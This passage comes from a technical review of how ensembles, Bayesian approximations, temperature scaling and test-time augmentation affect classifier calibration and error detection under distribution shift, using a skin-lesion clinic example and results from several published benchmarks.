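Pixel values have a maximum, so photographs can't move arbitrarily far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) notes that its theorem about arbitrarily high confidence therefore doesn't directly apply to images. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) lists saturation as one of several causes of misplaced confidence on unfamiliar images, and reports that it was absent in one standard image network and minor in another. High confidence also doesn't guarantee that a prediction is stable under small changes to the input. Kalita and Singh attacked images with tiny changes designed to produce confident errors, and found that ordinary alterations often changed those wrong predictions. When the attacker did not know about the check, their consistency score separated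 attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for plain confidence.

Still, the example shows that a small spread should not be taken as evidence of what the model has learned. *CUPID* (2026) proposes gradient size as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, on the grounds that small gradients imply stability and large ones suggest a gap in what the model has learned. Its argument concerns inputs close to familiar ones. Far from the training data, where the clinic would most want a warning, a small gradient may mean only that the output has saturated.

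### Errors that every copy shares

The score can also miss errors caused by the blue tint in the Sydney photographs. Every altered copy of a photograph has the same tint, so the model can give all of them the same wrong diagnosis. Adding colour changes to the set of alterations would fix this case, but only someone who already suspected the camera would know to add them. Other shifts can't be reproduced by altering a photograph. For example, no rotation or change in brightness turns a common form of melanoma into a rare one.

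In Kalita and Singh's example with retinal scans, only 8% of the training scans showed drusen, small deposits under the retina, compared with a quarter of the test scans. One network recognised 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its answers on other scans. To check whether the imbalance could cause this, they removed all but 2% of the birds and cats from the CIFAR-10 training photographs. The network trained on the remaining photographs recognised 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, yet its answers for these classes stayed the same under 82% of the alterations. It had learned that these classes were rare, and altering the picture did not change that.

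Training can also remove the signal directly. Developers routinely train networks to give the same answer when an image is rotated or brightened. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) adds an explicit penalty for differences between the outputs on an image and on its perturbed copy, and shows that lowering the penalty lowers the model's average sensitivity to those perturbations. If training succeeds completely, all copies give identical outputs, and Kahl and colleagues point out that the mutual information over the alterations is then zero on the training data. This training doesn't ensure that the outputs are correct on a new kind of photograph, so a clinic that tests with the same alterations may see outputs that agree because of the training, even when they are wrong.

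Language models have a similar problem with what Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, call "stubborn hallucinations". They define these as false statements that a model repeats with high confidence each time it answers, even after small changes to the embeddings of the question. Comparing outputs cannot distinguish these errors from facts, but Liew and colleagues find that the training loss curves on average 2.5 times as sharply around them as around well-supported facts. They detect this by adding noise to the question and measuring how the gradient with respect to the model's weights changes. This may well catch some errors that the copies share, but it requires access to the model's internals.

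Spread also misses underconfidence. Kalita and Singh trained the last layer of one network for only 50 steps, which left it severely miscalibrated, with 79% accuracy and 26% average confidence. Its consistency score was still 0.945, almost the same as the fully trained version's 0.955, because perturbing the image barely changed its low confidence.

### Alterations that change the right answer

Spread can also be large when the original prediction is correct. Shanmugam and colleagues describe a photograph of a palace in which cropping and enlarging emphasize the dome. "Dome" is another class in the dataset and a reasonable label for the crop. Similarly, size helps distinguish leatherback turtles from terrapins, and enlarging the picture removes that evidence. In such cases, predictions for the copies disagree because the edits have changed the evidence for the label.

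The harm depends on the class. In a collection of flower photographs, crops helped the classifier with roses, whose petal texture appears in any part of the picture, but hurt it with bougainvilleas, because a crop can leave out the white stamen that identifies the flower. Using the same alterations for every class would tend to give some classes more spread than others, regardless of how accurately the classifier labels them. Enlarging a lesion is questionable for the skin clinic for a similar reason, since dermatologists treat size as a sign of melanoma.

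An alteration can cause a false alarm even if anyone would give the altered picture the same label. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, trained four types of model on three sets of unaltered medical images, then averaged each model's predictions over 50 altered copies of each image. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and image set. In the worst case, the accuracy of a network for tissue slides fell from 87.0% to 55.4%. Medeiros attributes much of this to batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network using averages recorded in training. Those averages no longer fit when the images have changed. The images were only 28 pixels wide, so a 15-degree rotation alters a large share of the pixels, and accuracy may fall less on larger photographs.

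Training the network on altered copies should reduce such false alarms, but at the risk of making the copies agree on errors too.

### What averaging does to confidence

Averaged confidence has a bias of its own. On any copy, no class can have a higher probability than that copy's top class. The confidence of the average therefore can't exceed the average of the confidences:

$$\max_c \bar p_c \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_c p_{t,c}$$

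The two sides are equal if one class comes top on every copy. Otherwise, the left side is smaller.

Confidence tends to fall even when the copies agree on the class, because of the shape of the logistic curve. Starting from a logit of 1, which is a probability of 0.731, an increase of 0.5 raises the probability by 0.087, but a decrease of 0.5 lowers it by 0.109. Equal changes in both directions therefore lower the average probability. If the program averages logits instead, the changes cancel and the confidence stays at 0.731. Confidence can still rise for some photographs. For example, an original with a confidence of 0.6 and two copies with 0.9 average to 0.8.

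Lower confidence is an improvement only if the model was overconfident to begin with. Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, show this for separately trained networks. They explain the fall in confidence by the concavity of entropy, which also makes mutual information positive when predictions differ, so the argument applies to altered copies of a single network too.

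| Networks | ECE of single networks | ECE after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, overconfident | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-100, each corrected by temperature scaling first | 2.1% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with added noise, trained with mixup | 6.6% | 15.1% |

Averaging improved the calibration of the overconfident networks but badly worsened that of the well-calibrated ones, which became underconfident. The bottom row is a case of distribution shift. Mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of images and their labels, typically makes networks underconfident even before averaging. In the bottom row, the average still had a better Brier score than the single networks (0.511 against 0.549), partly because accuracy rose from 59% to 65%. Rahaman and Thiery recommend applying temperature scaling after averaging, which reduced the ECE to 3.4% on CIFAR-100 and 1.7% on the noisy images.

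Medeiros found the same pattern with altered copies. Averaging predictions across the copies reduced the ECE of a poorly calibrated network for skin lesions from 0.196 to 0.039, but raised the ECE of a well-calibrated network for blood cells from 0.011 to 0.136. The blood-cell network's accuracy also fell by 15 percentage points, so lower confidence can't be the whole explanation.

Networks are usually overconfident under shift, so a method that lowers confidence will often improve calibration there even if it doesn't identify any errors. It also lowers confidence least for severe errors, where the clinic needs the largest correction. In the saturation example, averaging lowers confidence in the mild error by 0.010 and in the severe one by 0.0003.

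### Why separately trained models can disagree

Perturbing an input explores only a small neighbourhood of one trained network. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Network* (2024) shows that a small change to the input has the same effect as a suitable small change to the first layer's weights. But retraining from a different random start can produce quite different weights, with class boundaries in other places.

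That difference matters most when each network's output barely changes under small alterations to the photograph. Suppose one network gives the Sydney photograph a logit of 6 for "harmless" and another gives it −6. Rotating the photograph produces a spread of about 0.0012 in each network's probability. Between the two networks, the probabilities are 0.9975 and 0.0025, with a standard deviation of almost 0.5. The ensemble therefore detects uncertainty that testing either network alone on altered copies would miss.

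The score depends on the networks giving different answers, and often they don't. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) compares networks trained on the same 10,000 images from CIFAR-100 with different random starts. On average, each network was wrong on 68.1% of test images, but pairs of networks disagreed on only 59.5%. A pair therefore agreed on 40.5% of the images, although each network was right on only 31.9%, so both must have given the same wrong answer on at least 8.6%. Networks trained on different sets of images disagreed more, on 69.8%. Training on the same data evidently teaches networks some of the same mistakes, so five networks trained on the Barcelona photographs could all mistake the Sydney tint for a sign of a harmless mole.

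Ulmer and Cinà extend their proof to ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, showing that the variance and mutual information between networks also settle at fixed values far enough from the training data. These values may be high or low, depending on whether the networks happen to agree. In their experiments on artificial data, an ensemble trained to encourage differences between its members had fewer of these large regions of constant certainty. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), however, finds that ensembles disagree most on the inputs where a larger single network would also improve most, and concludes that a well-chosen single model can match their advantage under shift.

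## How ensembles and Bayesian methods behave under shift

Disagreement between separately trained networks helps the Sydney clinic only if it tends to appear where the networks are wrong. Researchers have tested this on data including blurred photographs, scans from other hospitals and intensive-care records. Ensembles have usually performed best under shift, but their calibration gets worse too, and several results contradict the usual ranking.

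### Three sources of varied predictions

Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights before it has seen any data. Training data turn the prior into a posterior, which favours weights that explain the data well. The ideal prediction for an input $x$ averages over every possible set of weights $w$, each counted according to its posterior probability. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a large network, so practical methods use a limited number $S$ of weight sets:

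$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,w_s)$$

In a deep ensemble, each $w_s$ comes from a separate training run on the same data. The procedure does not compute a posterior, although many researchers treat the ensemble as a rough sample from one.

Monte Carlo dropout trains one network while switching off a random selection of its units at each step. Networks trained this way ordinarily use all their units after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off, so each run on a photograph uses a slightly different network. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, summarize the theoretical argument that this training approximates variational inference.

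Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q$. In the common "mean-field" version, every weight has its own mean and standard deviation, independent of the other weights. Training adjusts them to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(D\mid w)\bigr]-\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The expectation is high if weights drawn from $q$ give the correct training labels a high probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a penalty that grows as $q$ moves away from the prior $p$. A weight that strongly affects the training predictions ends up with a small standard deviation, while one that has little effect on them can keep a large one. To make a prediction, the program repeatedly draws a value for every weight and runs the network.

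| Method | Training | Storage | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of ten | Ten runs | Ten networks | Ten passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run | One network | One pass per sample |
| Variational inference | One run, often difficult | About two networks | One pass per sample |

The storage figures come from Ovadia and colleagues, who drew 128 samples per image for dropout and variational inference in their main photograph tests. With that many samples, dropout takes little computation to train but needs far more per photograph than an ensemble of ten. They found diminishing returns beyond about five samples, so a clinic could use fewer than 128.

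*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these methods by how many "basins" they explore, where a basin is a region of similar, well-performing weights around one trained solution. Variational inference stays in a single basin, while the members of an ensemble can land in several.

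### The benchmark of 2019

The comparison that Ovadia and colleagues published in 2019 is still a reference point for later studies. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, newsgroup posts, 37 million records of online advertisements, and bacterial DNA. They corrupted the photographs in 16 ways at five strengths each, producing 80 shifted versions of each test set. They tested ensembles of ten members, temperature scaling fitted on unshifted validation data, and Bayesian methods, including versions that vary only the last layer.

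Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both fell with every method as the shift grew. The table gives the median and upper-quartile ECE across the 80 shifted test sets. Variational inference was too hard to train on ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
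| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, dropout and the ensemble performed about equally at the median, and the ensemble did better only on the harder sets. Dropout's low ECE on ImageNet overstates how well it did, because its median Brier score there was slightly worse than the plain network's (0.754 against 0.733).

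Most of the ensemble's gain came from the first five networks, though adding more, up to 50, still helped a little. Ovadia and colleagues also checked whether the ensemble did better only because it had more weights. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its accuracy or calibration under medium and strong shifts.

Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data and under slight shifts but failed as the corruptions grew stronger, because it divides every logit by a number fitted to familiar data. For example, a two-class network might report 95% confidence (a logit of 3) on a group of Barcelona photographs but be right on only 88% of them. Dividing the logit by 1.5 corrects the confidence to 88%. If the network gives a group of Sydney photographs the same logit but is right on only 60%, the corrected confidence is still 88%. Lowering it to 60% would take a divisor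 of about 7.4, which can't be estimated from the Barcelona data.

Two of the other datasets gave different rankings. On handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set but clearly the best Brier score when the digits were heavily rotated or shifted. It was less confident overall and less often confidently wrong. Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking on digits did not carry over to their other datasets, and variational inference performed poorly on the advertisements.

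The advertising test simulated shift by replacing a growing share of the categories in each record with random ones. The ensemble had the better Brier score over most of the range, but its median ECE of 0.100 was no better than the plain network's 0.097. Dropout had the lowest median ECE, at 0.085, and overtook the ensemble on Brier score when more than 60% of the categories were random. Temperature scaling made the network's calibration worse.

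All the methods did poorly on inputs from classes outside the training data. The DNA classifiers were trained on ten classes of bacteria and tested on a mixture of sequences from those classes and 60 others. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of its predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

An ensemble can be the best method under shift and still be poorly calibrated. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, a deep ensemble's ECE rose from 0.007 on ordinary images to 0.206 at the highest corruption strength, while its accuracy fell from 95% to 58%. The deep ensemble still beat dropout and BatchEnsemble, a method that saves computation by having its members share most of their weights. BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed, so sharing the weights lost most of what makes an ensemble useful.

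### Real shifts and pretrained networks

Blurring test images by computer is convenient, but it doesn't capture the shift to a new hospital, where the equipment, the patients and the frequency of disease may all change at once. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore used eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts, including new mammography scanners, different stains on tissue slides, and wildlife cameras in new places. They trained 420 models, some from random weights and some by fine-tuning foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images.

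The fine-tuned models were better calibrated on familiar data and under shift, whichever correction the researchers applied afterwards. In a separate test of model size, the researchers attributed the gain to pretraining rather than to the number of weights. One possible reason is that a broad pretraining dataset already contains images resembling the shifted test set, which would make the shift smaller for these models. The benefit might then be weaker for kinds of images that are rare in such datasets.

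Ensembles of only three models also improved calibration on both kinds of data. Ensembles of fine-tuned models gave the best results overall.

Roschewitz and colleagues compared two ways of applying temperature scaling. Correcting each network before averaging gave lower ECE under shift, while correcting the average afterwards tended to give lower ECE on familiar data. This fits Rahaman and Thiery's earlier finding that averaging well-calibrated networks produces an underconfident ensemble. Correcting the average removes that underconfidence, which helps on Barcelona photographs. In Sydney, however, the underconfidence is probably useful because it offsets some of the overconfidence that the shift causes.

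Adding unrelated images of textures to the calibration data, at a ratio of about one to ten, produced the same trade-off. For single networks, this lowered ECE under shift on every task, but sometimes made calibration considerably worse on familiar data. For ensembles, it often worsened calibration in both settings. A developer therefore can't simply combine every technique that works alone, and needs to decide how much calibration on familiar data to give up for better calibration under shift.

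Studies from 2026 mostly support this. Sørensen and colleagues compared nine approximate Bayesian and ensemble methods using networks trained to recognize sleep stages in recordings from mice. They tested the networks on mice with narcolepsy, on recordings from other laboratories, and on rats. Methods that combined several basins did best, and averaging generally improved accuracy and calibration under shift, but only slightly on familiar recordings. Averaging also often helped detect faulty signals, but not the moments on which two human scorers disagreed. That makes sense if the scorers disagree because the signal itself is ambiguous, since separately trained networks could all learn to give the same 50–50 answer.

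*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling fitted on clear satellite images did not reduce one model's ECE under heavy cloud, which was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped only partly. A Gaussian process classifier, which bases its confidence on similarity to training examples, roughly halved the overconfidence. Ovadia and colleagues tested a similar last layer on CIFAR-10, where it did not beat the last-layer versions of dropout and variational inference.

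The weakness also appears in regression. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tests models that predict a number and an interval around it, and measures coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the interval. Bayesian networks, dropout and deep ensembles averaged 96% coverage on familiar data. Under the hardest shift, coverage fell sharply, and no method that made a prediction for every case kept its target coverage.

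### Why a more exact Bayesian average can do worse

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that closer approximations to the posterior average were less robust in many of their tests. If averaging over the posterior is the ideal, they should have been more robust. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, as when someone blurs a photograph of a cat.

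Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a computationally intensive sampling method that comes much closer to the true posterior than dropout or variational inference. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a Bayesian network sampled this way was over five percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained one, but on heavily pixelated images its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the conventional network. In a test with handwritten digits, one version of the Bayesian network did no better than guessing under fog and changed brightness, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

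The explanation starts with pixels that never vary, such as the corner pixels in the standard collection of handwritten digits, which are black (zero) in every training image. A network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the weights on these pixels have no effect on its output for any training image. The training data therefore contain no information about these weights. Their posterior is the same as their prior, so each network the sampler draws has random values for them.

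Those random weights do no harm while the border pixels are black. Suppose that the digit contributes 2 to the input of some unit, and that noise raises 100 border pixels from 0 to a brightness of 0.3. If the prior gives each border weight a standard deviation of 1, the border's contribution has a standard deviation of $0.3\times\sqrt{100}=3$. The noise then typically contributes more to the unit's input than the digit does.

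Conventional training avoids this because it usually includes a penalty on large weights. The border weights don't improve the fit to the training data, so the penalty shrinks them towards zero and the network ignores the border.

Izmailov and colleagues prove that the problem with constant pixels also arises whenever some weighted sum of the input pixels has the same value in every training image. For convolutional networks, it is enough for this to hold within small patches of the image. Noise tends to break such patterns, while rotating or shifting the image tends to preserve them. In the experiments, the exact Bayesian networks performed much better on rotated or shifted images than on noisy ones. A prior that allows the weights little variation in directions where the training images don't vary removed much of the problem, but the network still did worse than a conventionally trained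 one on images with altered contrast.

Deep ensembles largely avoid this problem because each member is trained conventionally, and dropout is a modified form of the same training. Variational inference is harder to explain. Its KL penalty also pulls irrelevant weights towards the prior, yet Izmailov and colleagues list it among the methods that perform well under covariate shift. The success of these approximations is not evidence that exact Bayesian averaging would perform even better.

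Their experiments measured accuracy rather than calibration. If a bright border makes a Bayesian network's predictions erratic, its samples may at least disagree, which would be a useful warning. An ensemble whose members are all unaffected by the border is more likely to answer correctly, but its uncertainty does not rise because of the border.

### When the rankings change

In *Shifts 2.0*, Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022) compared methods for outlining multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. They trained on scans from four places in France and the Netherlands and tested on scans from Lausanne, Switzerland. Overlap measures how well the outlines match those drawn by experts, with 100 as a perfect score. Remaining error is the area under a curve that shows how the error changes as correct answers replace predictions, starting with the most uncertain, so lower is better.

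| Method, on scans from Lausanne | Overlap | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| One plain network | 55.8 | 9.87 |
| Ensemble of five | 57.5 | 7.40 |
| One network trained with dropout | 54.4 | 9.71 |
| The same, averaged over five dropout runs | 50.1 | 7.89 |

Averaging over dropout runs made the outlines worse but improved the remaining error. Malinin and colleagues take this as evidence that a less accurate system can compensate by indicating its mistakes better. The comparison isn't quite clean, because they used output entropy for single networks and a measure of disagreement for the averaged ones. Training with dropout also seems to have suited this network badly, since it lowered the overlap on familiar scans as well.

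In their other task, predicting the engine power of a cargo ship in new weather and at later dates, dropout did slightly better than a plain network and variational inference was the best single method. An ensemble of variational networks was better again on the real data. (The methods are not exclusive, and several of the strongest results in this literature come from combining them.)

Band and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could be used to choose which patients to refer to an expert. They trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs from the United States, then tested them on photographs from India. AUC in the table measures how well the predicted probability separates diseased from healthy eyes, not how well the uncertainty detects errors. If the uncertainty is useful, both AUC and accuracy should rise on the remaining eyes once the most uncertain 70%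 are referred.

| Method, on photographs from India | AUC, all eyes | AUC, after referral | Accuracy, all eyes | Accuracy, after referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 92.2% | 55.4% | 86.2% | 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.0% | 65.3% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| Deep ensemble of three | 94.2% | 67.4% | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 91.4% | 93.0% | 84.1% | 92.7% |

The deep ensemble looks best and variational inference worst before any referral, but the order reverses after referral. The ensemble's AUC falls steeply even though its accuracy rises, which can happen when most of the remaining eyes belong to one class and the ensemble confidently misclassifies the few exceptions. In a screening programme, those exceptions could be the patients who most need treatment.

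On American photographs, referral improved both measures for all four methods, and dropout did best. A hospital that tested only on those photographs would have chosen dropout and expected referral to work in India. AUC before referral would not have revealed the problem either, since it was higher on the Indian photographs than on the American ones for every method in the table.

The type of shift also mattered. Uncertainty was useful when Band and colleagues trained networks on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. Dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half of the cases, while the plain network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. Severe disease often looks like a stronger version of moderate disease, so what the networks had learned still applied.

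### Unfamiliar patients in tabular data

These methods may also work better on images than on other kinds of data. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, trained networks to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure from the first 48 hours. They then tested whether uncertainty estimates from methods such as dropout, variational inference and several kinds of ensemble could distinguish unfamiliar patients from familiar ones.

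One experiment multiplied a single randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. For most methods, the corrupted records became harder to detect as the values became more extreme, when they should have become easier. The AUROC fell well below the 0.5 of random guessing, so the networks assigned lower uncertainty to corrupted records than to real ones.

In another experiment, Ulmer and colleagues excluded a group of patients from training and then tested on it. Newborns were detectable, but none of the methods picked out the other groups, defined by ethnicity, sex, diagnosis or type of admission. This failure was dangerous for emergency admissions because the networks predicted deaths noticeably less well for these patients, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 compared with about 0.85 for patients in general, yet the networks' uncertainty barely differed.

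The proof by Ulmer and Cinà suggests that confidence can stay high far from the training data. For example, a patient with an impossible heart rate may lie deep inside the region where a network predicts survival. Ulmer and colleagues explain that averaging several networks widens the band of uncertainty along the region's boundary, because each network places the boundary slightly differently, but the band is unlikely to reach a patient so far from it.

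Variational inference and an "anchored" ensemble were better at detecting the multiplied features. Anchoring pulls each member towards a different random point, which probably keeps the members from learning the same solution. Variational inference may have done better because it failed to fit the data. Ulmer and colleagues suspect this is why its predictions varied, because its AUROC for predicting deaths was only 0.63 on one of the hospital datasets. Neither method was consistently good at recognizing the patient groups.

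### Ensembles of networks trained on softened labels

Developers often combine ensembles with data augmentation during training to improve calibration more than either method does alone. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, found that the combination can fail to do so on familiar data. The cause is augmentation that changes the labels as well as the images.

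Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels during training. Label smoothing changes only the labels, moving a little probability from the correct class to all the others. Both make a network less confident, and averaging several such networks lowers confidence further.

Suppose four networks each classify 95% of familiar pictures correctly but have an average confidence of only 90% because they were trained on softened labels. Averaging their predictions might raise accuracy to 96% and lower confidence to 87%, widening the gap from five points to nine. On corrupted pictures, where accuracy might be only 75%, the same reduction in confidence would help.

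Wen and colleagues found this pattern with deep ensembles, dropout and BatchEnsemble. The table shows their results for BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-100, with the error on corrupted images averaged over 15 types of corruption. All three versions used AugMix, which combines several random alterations of an image but keeps its label.

| Training | ECE, ordinary images | ECE, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
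| AugMix | 2.96% | 7.1% |
| AugMix and Mixup | 4.19% | 4.8% |
| AugMix and selective Mixup | 2.35% | 4.4% |

The proposed remedy, Selective Mixup, checks after each pass through the training data which classes the network is overconfident about and blends pictures only for those. In one run on CIFAR-10, it blended pictures of cats and dogs almost all the time but rarely those of cars and ships.

Flips, crops and other alterations that keep the label don't cause this compounding, so the warning in the title is too broad. They can also improve an ensemble by making its members differ. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) trains each network with a different type of augmentation and includes some unaltered images to protect calibration on familiar data. It reports better accuracy and calibration on both familiar and shifted images.

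## Whether augmentation keeps image classifiers calibrated under shift

Averaging one network's predictions over altered copies of a picture works surprisingly well on familiar data. Under shift, it usually improves calibration a little, but the network remains far worse calibrated than on familiar data.

### How many networks the copies are worth

In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) compared ways of averaging predictions on test images from the same source as the training images. Their main measure is the log-likelihood, the average of $\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the method gives to the correct class. They usually report it with the sign reversed, so lower is better. A probability of 0.9 then gives 0.105, and 0.5 gives 0.693.

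A badly chosen temperature can make a good method score worse than a poor one. Ashukha and colleagues therefore applied temperature scaling to every method before scoring it, fitting the temperature on half of the test images and scoring the method on the other half. The resulting "calibrated log-likelihood" measures how good a method's probabilities are after this correction, so it doesn't show how well calibrated they were beforehand.

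They then express each score as a number of networks. The deep ensemble equivalent of a method $m$ that averages $k$ predictions is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that does at least as well:

$$\text{DEE}_m(k)=\min\{\,l\ge 1:\ \text{CLL}_{\text{DE}}(l)\ \ge\ \text{CLL}_m(k)\,\}$$

CLL is the calibrated log-likelihood, not negated, so higher is better. The ensemble size $l$ need not be a whole number. On ImageNet, 50 samples from variational inference matched an ensemble of only 1.2 networks, while 50 sets of weights saved at intervals during one long training run matched an ensemble of 4.2.

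TTA did much better. The table gives the reversed scores on ImageNet, where lower is better.

| Predictions averaged | One network, altered copies | Separate networks, unaltered image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unaltered image) | 0.938 | 0.935 |
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.823 |
| 10 | 0.851 | 0.805 |
| 50 | 0.805 | 0.788 |

One network using test-time augmentation (TTA) on 50 altered copies of each image scored the same as an ensemble of ten networks. It needed five times as many passes per image, but only one training run. Ashukha and colleagues write that one network with TTA performs close to an ensemble of the same size. This is fair at 50 predictions, but it overstates TTA's performance at five.

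Altered copies of an image are also a much poorer substitute for additional networks when the images are small. For one network type on CIFAR-100, using a hundred altered copies improved the score from 0.797 to 0.738 (lower is better), while using ten separate networks brought it to 0.595. Ashukha and colleagues suggest that tiny images leave little room for varied alterations.

Altered copies sometimes worsen calibration even on familiar data. When each member of an ImageNet ensemble received its own altered copy of the image, accuracy rose but the log-likelihood before temperature scaling got worse. The cause was the very strong random cropping customary for ImageNet. Milder crops avoided the problem, although strong crops could give better final results once the temperature was refitted.

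### Searching for better alterations

Most of the same researchers then asked which alterations work best. In *Greedy Policy Search*, Molchanov, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) build a list from a pool of about 1,000 candidates, each a short chain of alterations such as a rotation followed by a change in contrast. They apply every candidate to labelled validation images and store the trained network's predictions. They then repeatedly add the candidate that most improves the calibrated log-likelihood of the averaged predictions, until the list is long enough.

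Choosing candidates by accuracy gave worse results, even when the results were measured by accuracy. On CIFAR-100, one network reached 81.2% accuracy when the search maximized accuracy and 82.2% when it maximized the calibrated log-likelihood. Molchanov and colleagues explain that accuracy is too noisy to guide the search. Maximizing the ordinary log-likelihood favours mild alterations, because strong ones worsen calibration, which lowers the log-likelihood even when adjusting the temperature would correct the calibration.

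Molchanov and colleagues tested the chosen lists on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet pictures with 15 types of corruption at five strengths. Although the search had used only clean pictures, its lists gave lower error rates than random crops and flips in most cases. Strong alterations of already corrupted pictures helped more than gentle ones, which they call somewhat counter-intuitive. These results are evidence that TTA can make answers more accurate under shift, but the tests measured only error rates, so they don't show whether the confidence improves. The tests also left out ensembles.

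On clean data, they found that the best temperature for TTA fell as the number of copies grew, presumably because averaging more copies already softens the prediction. Recalibrating TTA with a temperature fitted to single images may therefore soften the averaged prediction too much.

### Adding copies to a calibrator

Hekler and colleagues fitted their calibrators to single images, then applied them to logits averaged over the original image and four altered copies. They tested four calibrators: ordinary temperature scaling, a blend of three versions of the prediction at fixed temperatures, isotonic regression, and a form of isotonic regression that preserves accuracy. Isotonic regression replaces each confidence with a value from a rising step function fitted to the labelled images.

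The tests covered nine convolutional networks: five ResNets, two DenseNets and two VGG networks. Hekler and colleagues applied 19 types of corruption at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, creating 95 shifted test sets for each. ECE and Brier score both rose substantially as the corruption grew stronger, with or without the copies, but adding the copies improved every calibrator on both measures. On CIFAR-100, the copies lowered the ECE, averaged over strengths and networks, for all 19 types of corruption.

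The skin classifiers were trained on photographs from Vienna, Queensland and Barcelona, and tested externally on 830 photographs from New York and 295 from Sydney. Brier scores were worse on both external sets than on photographs from the same sources as the training data, and the augmented copies again improved every calibrator.

It is less clear whether the copies improved calibration at these hospitals, because Hekler and colleagues report only Brier scores and log-likelihoods there, and both measures also improve when diagnoses are more accurate. On familiar skin photographs, adding the copies to temperature scaling raised accuracy from 85.1% to 86.9% and improved the Brier score from 0.212 to 0.193, but the ECE rose slightly, from 0.027 to 0.033. Some of the gain in New York and Sydney may also come from better diagnoses.

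Hekler and colleagues also tested selective prediction. The table shows one network, a ResNet with 34 layers, on the New York photographs.

| Confidence threshold | Temperature scaling: accepted | Right | With altered copies: accepted | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 794 | 71.5% | 787 | 73.7% |
| 0.75 | 612 | 74.8% | 612 | 77.1% |
| 0.80 | 540 | 75.2% | 540 | 78.7% |
| 0.95 | 130 | 83.8% | 119 | 85.7% |

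At a threshold of 0.80, both versions accept 540 photographs, so the comparison is fair. Using the copies gives about 19 more correct diagnoses, a useful gain for four extra passes. The last row is less reassuring, because only 119 of the 830 photographs are accepted and about 17 of those diagnoses are wrong. If the confidence were accurate, there would be about six errors at most.

Most of the improvement came from temperature scaling. Without it, the network gave 666 of the 830 New York photographs a confidence above 0.95 but classified only 74.3% of those correctly. The accuracies are also less impressive than they look, because 614 of the 830 photographs show harmless moles. Labelling every photograph "harmless" would be 74.0% accurate, slightly better than the network with TTA at the lowest threshold. The figures don't separate missed melanomas from false alarms, which a clinic would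 want to know.

### Changing the confidence but not the answer

Conde and colleagues remove the confusion between better answers and better confidence by keeping the original answer. Their method mixes the original prediction with one computed from the copies:

$$p=(1-\omega)\,p^{0}+\omega\;\text{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i z^i\Bigr)$$

$p^0$ is the probabilities for the unaltered picture, and $z^i$ is the average logits over all copies with alteration type $i$, such as crops. The weights $w_i$ and an upper limit for $\omega$ come from 1,000 labelled validation pictures. For each new picture, the program starts with $\omega$ at its limit and lowers it in steps of 0.01 until the mixture has the same top class as $p^0$.

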